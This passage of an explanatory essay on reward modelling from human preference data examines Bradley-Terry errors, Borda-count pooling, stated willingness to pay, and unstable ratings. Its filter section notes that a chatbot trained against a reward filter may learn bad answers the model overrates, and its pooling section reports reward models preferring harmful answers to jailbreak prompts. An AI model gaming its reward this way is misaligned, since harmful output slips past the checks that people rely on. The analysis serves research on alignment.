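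Suppose the probability of preferring Paris to Rome is 0.50, and the probability of preferring Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone is 0.99. The chain rule then predicts a 0.99 probability of preferring Paris plus a dollar to Rome, but the true figure is about one half. Combining a strong preference with an even one looked safe earlier, and the prediction here is stable, but it is wrong.

Collecting judgements on the third pair reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. With equal numbers of judgements on all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.81 for Paris plus a dollar over Paris, 0.68 for Paris plus a dollar over Rome, and 0.32 for Paris over Rome. All three are wrong, because no set of scores can make a dollar decisive when both options are Paris and irrelevant when one is Rome.

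For more than two answers, the derivation by Sun and colleagues assumes that a rater's biases towards different answers are independent. But whatever draws someone to Paris today draws them equally to Paris plus a dollar. This shared bias cancels when they compare those two options, so only the dollar matters, but it does affect how they compare either option with Rome. Tversky proposed a model in which people choose by the features that distinguish the options, so shared features have no effect.

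Chatbot answers can have the same structure. Paris might correspond to a good answer with a typo, Paris plus a dollar to the same answer with the typo fixed, and Rome to an equally good answer that takes a different approach. A developer who creates training pairs by making small edits will collect many near-certain preferences like the one for the corrected answer.

The mistake can also make the model rank two options in the wrong order. Suppose the traveller chooses Paris over a dull town with probability 0.99, and the dull town plus a dollar over the dull town alone with probability 0.999. The odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so the model predicts that they would choose the dull town plus a dollar over Paris with probability 0.91, when they would almost never do so. The model treats both probabilities as measures of how much more the traveller values one option than the other, but the second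 reflects only how easy the choice was.

### What a good test score leaves open

Developers normally test a reward model on pairs of answers held back from training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. These pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so if raters seldom compared two good answers, the test will include few such comparisons.

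Suppose 95% of the test pairs contain one good answer and one bad one, and the rest contain two good ones. A model that is right 99% of the time on the first group and guesses at random on the second scores 96.6%, even though it has learned nothing about which good answers are better. Two such models could get the same score and rank every pair of good answers in opposite order. This is a practical version of Xu and Kankanhalli's warning that models that behave alike in training may differ on unseen pairs.

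Unlimited data does not remove this limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if people's choices on the collected pairs fit a Bradley-Terry model, ideal training recovers those preference probabilities exactly. The guarantee covers only pairs in the data, so it does not extend to Paris plus a dollar against Rome if nobody was asked to compare them, even though the two collected preferences in that example fit the model perfectly.

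The same scores can be reliable enough for one job and not for another. Suppose every score has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and bad answers are 4.6 points worse than good ones. A filter that rejects everything scored below the midpoint between good and bad answers will let through about 1% of bad answers. But if a developer uses the scores to choose between two good answers that are half a point apart, they will pick the worse one 36% of the time.

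Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers makes this worse. If the scores of 100 equally good answers have errors of that size, the highest will typically be about 2.5 points too high. Using the model only to filter out bad answers relies on the part of it that is based on near-unanimous judgements, and leaves the choice among good answers to another method, such as asking people.

A filter also has limits. Scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so the developer has to set the threshold relative to other answers to the same prompt. The filter is also less effective against mildly bad answers, like the vague reply about poisonous herbs that outscored a reworded refusal in the Nemotron experiment. And if a developer trains a chatbot to get past the filter, the chatbot may learn to produce bad answers that the preference model overrates by unusually large amounts. The 1%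 figure would then no longer apply.

### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, conference version) argues that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a developer generates twenty answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that put the answers in the right order will select the same answer, even if the scale is stretched or squeezed.

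This removes part of the problem. If i really is better than j, it makes no difference to such a developer whether the model predicts 0.67 or 0.995. Many of the large swings described earlier are harmless for this reason.

But the order of two good answers can flip too, as it did when a fall of 0.02 in one near-certain preference put j ahead of i. The dull town overtook Paris even though the data contained no errors. A developer who needs only the order can ignore how far ahead an answer is, but for close pairs the order itself is uncertain.

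Sun and colleagues' guarantee shows the same gap. They prove that a model which agrees with the raters often enough will also match the true order. For one choice of their constants, the model must agree with 99.75% of judgements, and raters must pick the truly better answer at least 97.3% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. The model's order is then right for at least 75% of pairs, minus that share. This guarantee needs data in which close preferences are rare, because if raters were evenly split on one pair in ten, no model could agree with more than 95% of their judgements.

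They also propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts, from each answer alone, whether it won its comparison. This method requires no link between scores and pairwise probabilities, but developers must choose each answer's opponents at random. Otherwise, an answer that faced only bad rivals would look better than an equally good one that faced strong rivals.

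Sun and colleagues give two pieces of advice on collecting data that are hard to combine. They recommend comparing answers of similar quality, because score gaps are hard to estimate from near-certain preferences. They also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, because those answers differ more in quality on average and raters pick the better one more often. In their illustration, raters are right 67.5% of the time when the variance of the answers' values is 1, and 84.3% when it is 10. Labels on obvious pairs are more often correct, but a developer who wants to rank good answers needs judgements about good answers, even though more of those will be mistaken.

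Training can also improve a chatbot on some prompts at the expense of others, and knowing only which answer is better on each prompt doesn't tell a developer whether that trade is worthwhile. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs during DPO training, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs ended up higher than at the start.

### Pooling people who want different things

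When a preference probability of 0.99 means that 99% of people prefer one option, a single score has to combine their wishes with those of the other 1%. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), shows that if developers draw pairs uniformly at random and collect unlimited judgements, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average chance of beating the others.

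Borda count can rank a pair against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank i over j over k, and 40% rank j over k over i. Most people prefer i to j, but Borda count ranks j above i because everyone prefers j to k, while only 60% prefer i to k.

| Option | Against i | Against j | Against k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| j | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| k | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

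The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks j first and predicts that 58% of people would choose j over i, although 60% choose i. The data contain as many direct comparisons of i and j as of any other pair, and nobody has made a mistake. The unanimous preference for j over k changes how the model orders i and j. If the developer had left out k, the model would have ranked i first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can exploit this. If the 60% who favour i claimed to prefer k to j, j's average would drop to 0.40 and i would come first. A few raters could do this without giving any answer that looks careless.

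Borda count also leaves out how much people care. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of the students who give feedback come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of judgements go against it, so the model scores a response that includes it 1.4 points lower than one that leaves it out.

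If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the information would do more harm than good, with an average effect of −0.4 units. Every judgement would stay the same, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that the learned order matches the order of average value if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Paris and Paris plus a dollar don't meet this condition, and neither does the grant.

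Giving extra weight to people who care more isn't always right either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to serve whichever group has the most extreme preferences. Borda count dampens extremes because it replaces each person's values with something like a ranking. Whether that is a fault is an ethical question that depends on whose values are extreme, and choosing a training loss settles it without discussion.

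Pooling can also make strong preferences look close, as with the two groups of raters who ranked the same answers in opposite orders. Something similar can happen in hh-rlhf, where raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

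| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a pessimistic choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and ranks answers by the bottom of the range, which penalizes answers that do very well by one standard and very badly by the other. Ranking this way helped because a high score for helpfulness could not make up for the risk of harm. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average scores. On ordinary prompts, the model picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time with either ranking, two points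 below the ordinary model trained on both parts.

### Asking how much people care

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should measure preference intensity directly. Their theorem resembles the grant example, but it concerns a single developer instead of a group. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer may care more about the first prompt and another about the second. Both developers would make the same choice on each prompt, so a training method that uses only choices must select the same chatbot for both, and that chatbot will be the wrong one for one of the developers.

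As a remedy, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. Training then matches the gap between the two answers' scores to that amount, so it needs no link function. The raters reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

Measuring preferences in dollars works well for the travel examples, because an extra dollar adds the same value whether the alternative is Paris or Rome. If someone values Paris at $500 more than the dull town, they value it at $499 more than the dull town plus a dollar, so Paris still correctly ranks first. Changing a stated amount by one dollar changes any inferred gap by one dollar, so the amplification factor on this scale is always 1.

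Inferring a close preference from two strong ones is still hard. Suppose answers i and j are worth $500 and $490 more than a terrible answer. If people misjudge each amount by 10%, the inferred difference between i and j is $10, give or take about $70.

The experiments support the idea but don't settle it. In one, experienced raters judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which whole model they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the figures were 92% and 33%. This is the most direct evidence, because the raters' overall preference provided a separate check.

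Training on amounts earned 50% more reward in a simulation, but this is weaker evidence because the simulated amounts contained no human error. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on real judgements, it picked the preferred answer 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% with choices. Weighted by what raters said they would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on choices did better on style. These results are roughly what one would expect if amounts shifted training towards what people care about, but the differences are small.

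They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution has thinner tails than a logistic curve. This doesn't follow, because the model uses a logistic curve to describe how judgements of a single pair vary. It doesn't specify how the differences between answers vary across pairs.

Stated amounts are also imperfect, since nobody paid and people may name sums they would never hand over. Poorer people also have less to offer, so in the grant example the students with most to gain might name the smallest sums. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest, would correct for this, but it would also erase any real difference between someone who cares deeply about most answers and someone who cares about none of them. That hardly matters for one developer's preferences, but for a population, whether to rescale is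 another decision about whose wishes count.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

All of this assumes that people had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that they always do. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, and it depends on the question's wording or on what they happen to be thinking about.

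Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded request for much the same thing. For pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

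They sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by probable cause and attributed 57% to non-attitudes. These included all the inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings. But their definition of a non-attitude depends partly on whether the content could support a preference, so the result for generic content is close to circular.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. (The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping half the raters would move the overall average only about half as far.) Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Part of it may arise because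 someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

These are ratings rather than choices between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier. They also think people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But when a model predicts 0.67 for two good answers to a contested question, people may have no settled preference for the prediction to match. Asking them directly, the best remedy for a fragile prediction, would then produce a number that depends on how the developer phrased the question. Repeating some questions in different words would at least show whether this is happening.

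Some philosophers would drop preferences as the target. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the case that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made for this in 2024. They call the usual approach preferentist because it assumes that satisfying people's preferences also respects their values. One reason Li gives to doubt this is that people may want something because they are misinformed or have adjusted their hopes to poor circumstances. Another is that a bare preference leaves out the reasons behind it, which others would need to judge whether it should guide a system that affects them.

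According to Li, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system agree on norms for its role, like the professional standards that nurses and doctors follow. The system would then be more like a tool built for a purpose than a servant of everyone's wishes at once. Communities would have to do more under this approach, and Li warns that groups without the means to organize such discussions could lose out.

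A developer could represent the strongest preferences as norms instead of scores. If almost everyone rejects an answer because it explains how to poison someone, the developer could record that it breaks a rule, instead of estimating whether it is 5 or 9 points worse than a refusal. Someone would still have to decide which answers break the rule, and would sometimes be wrong, but a mistake about one answer would not change the scores of two acceptable ones. To choose between those two, the developer would still need data on which one people prefer.
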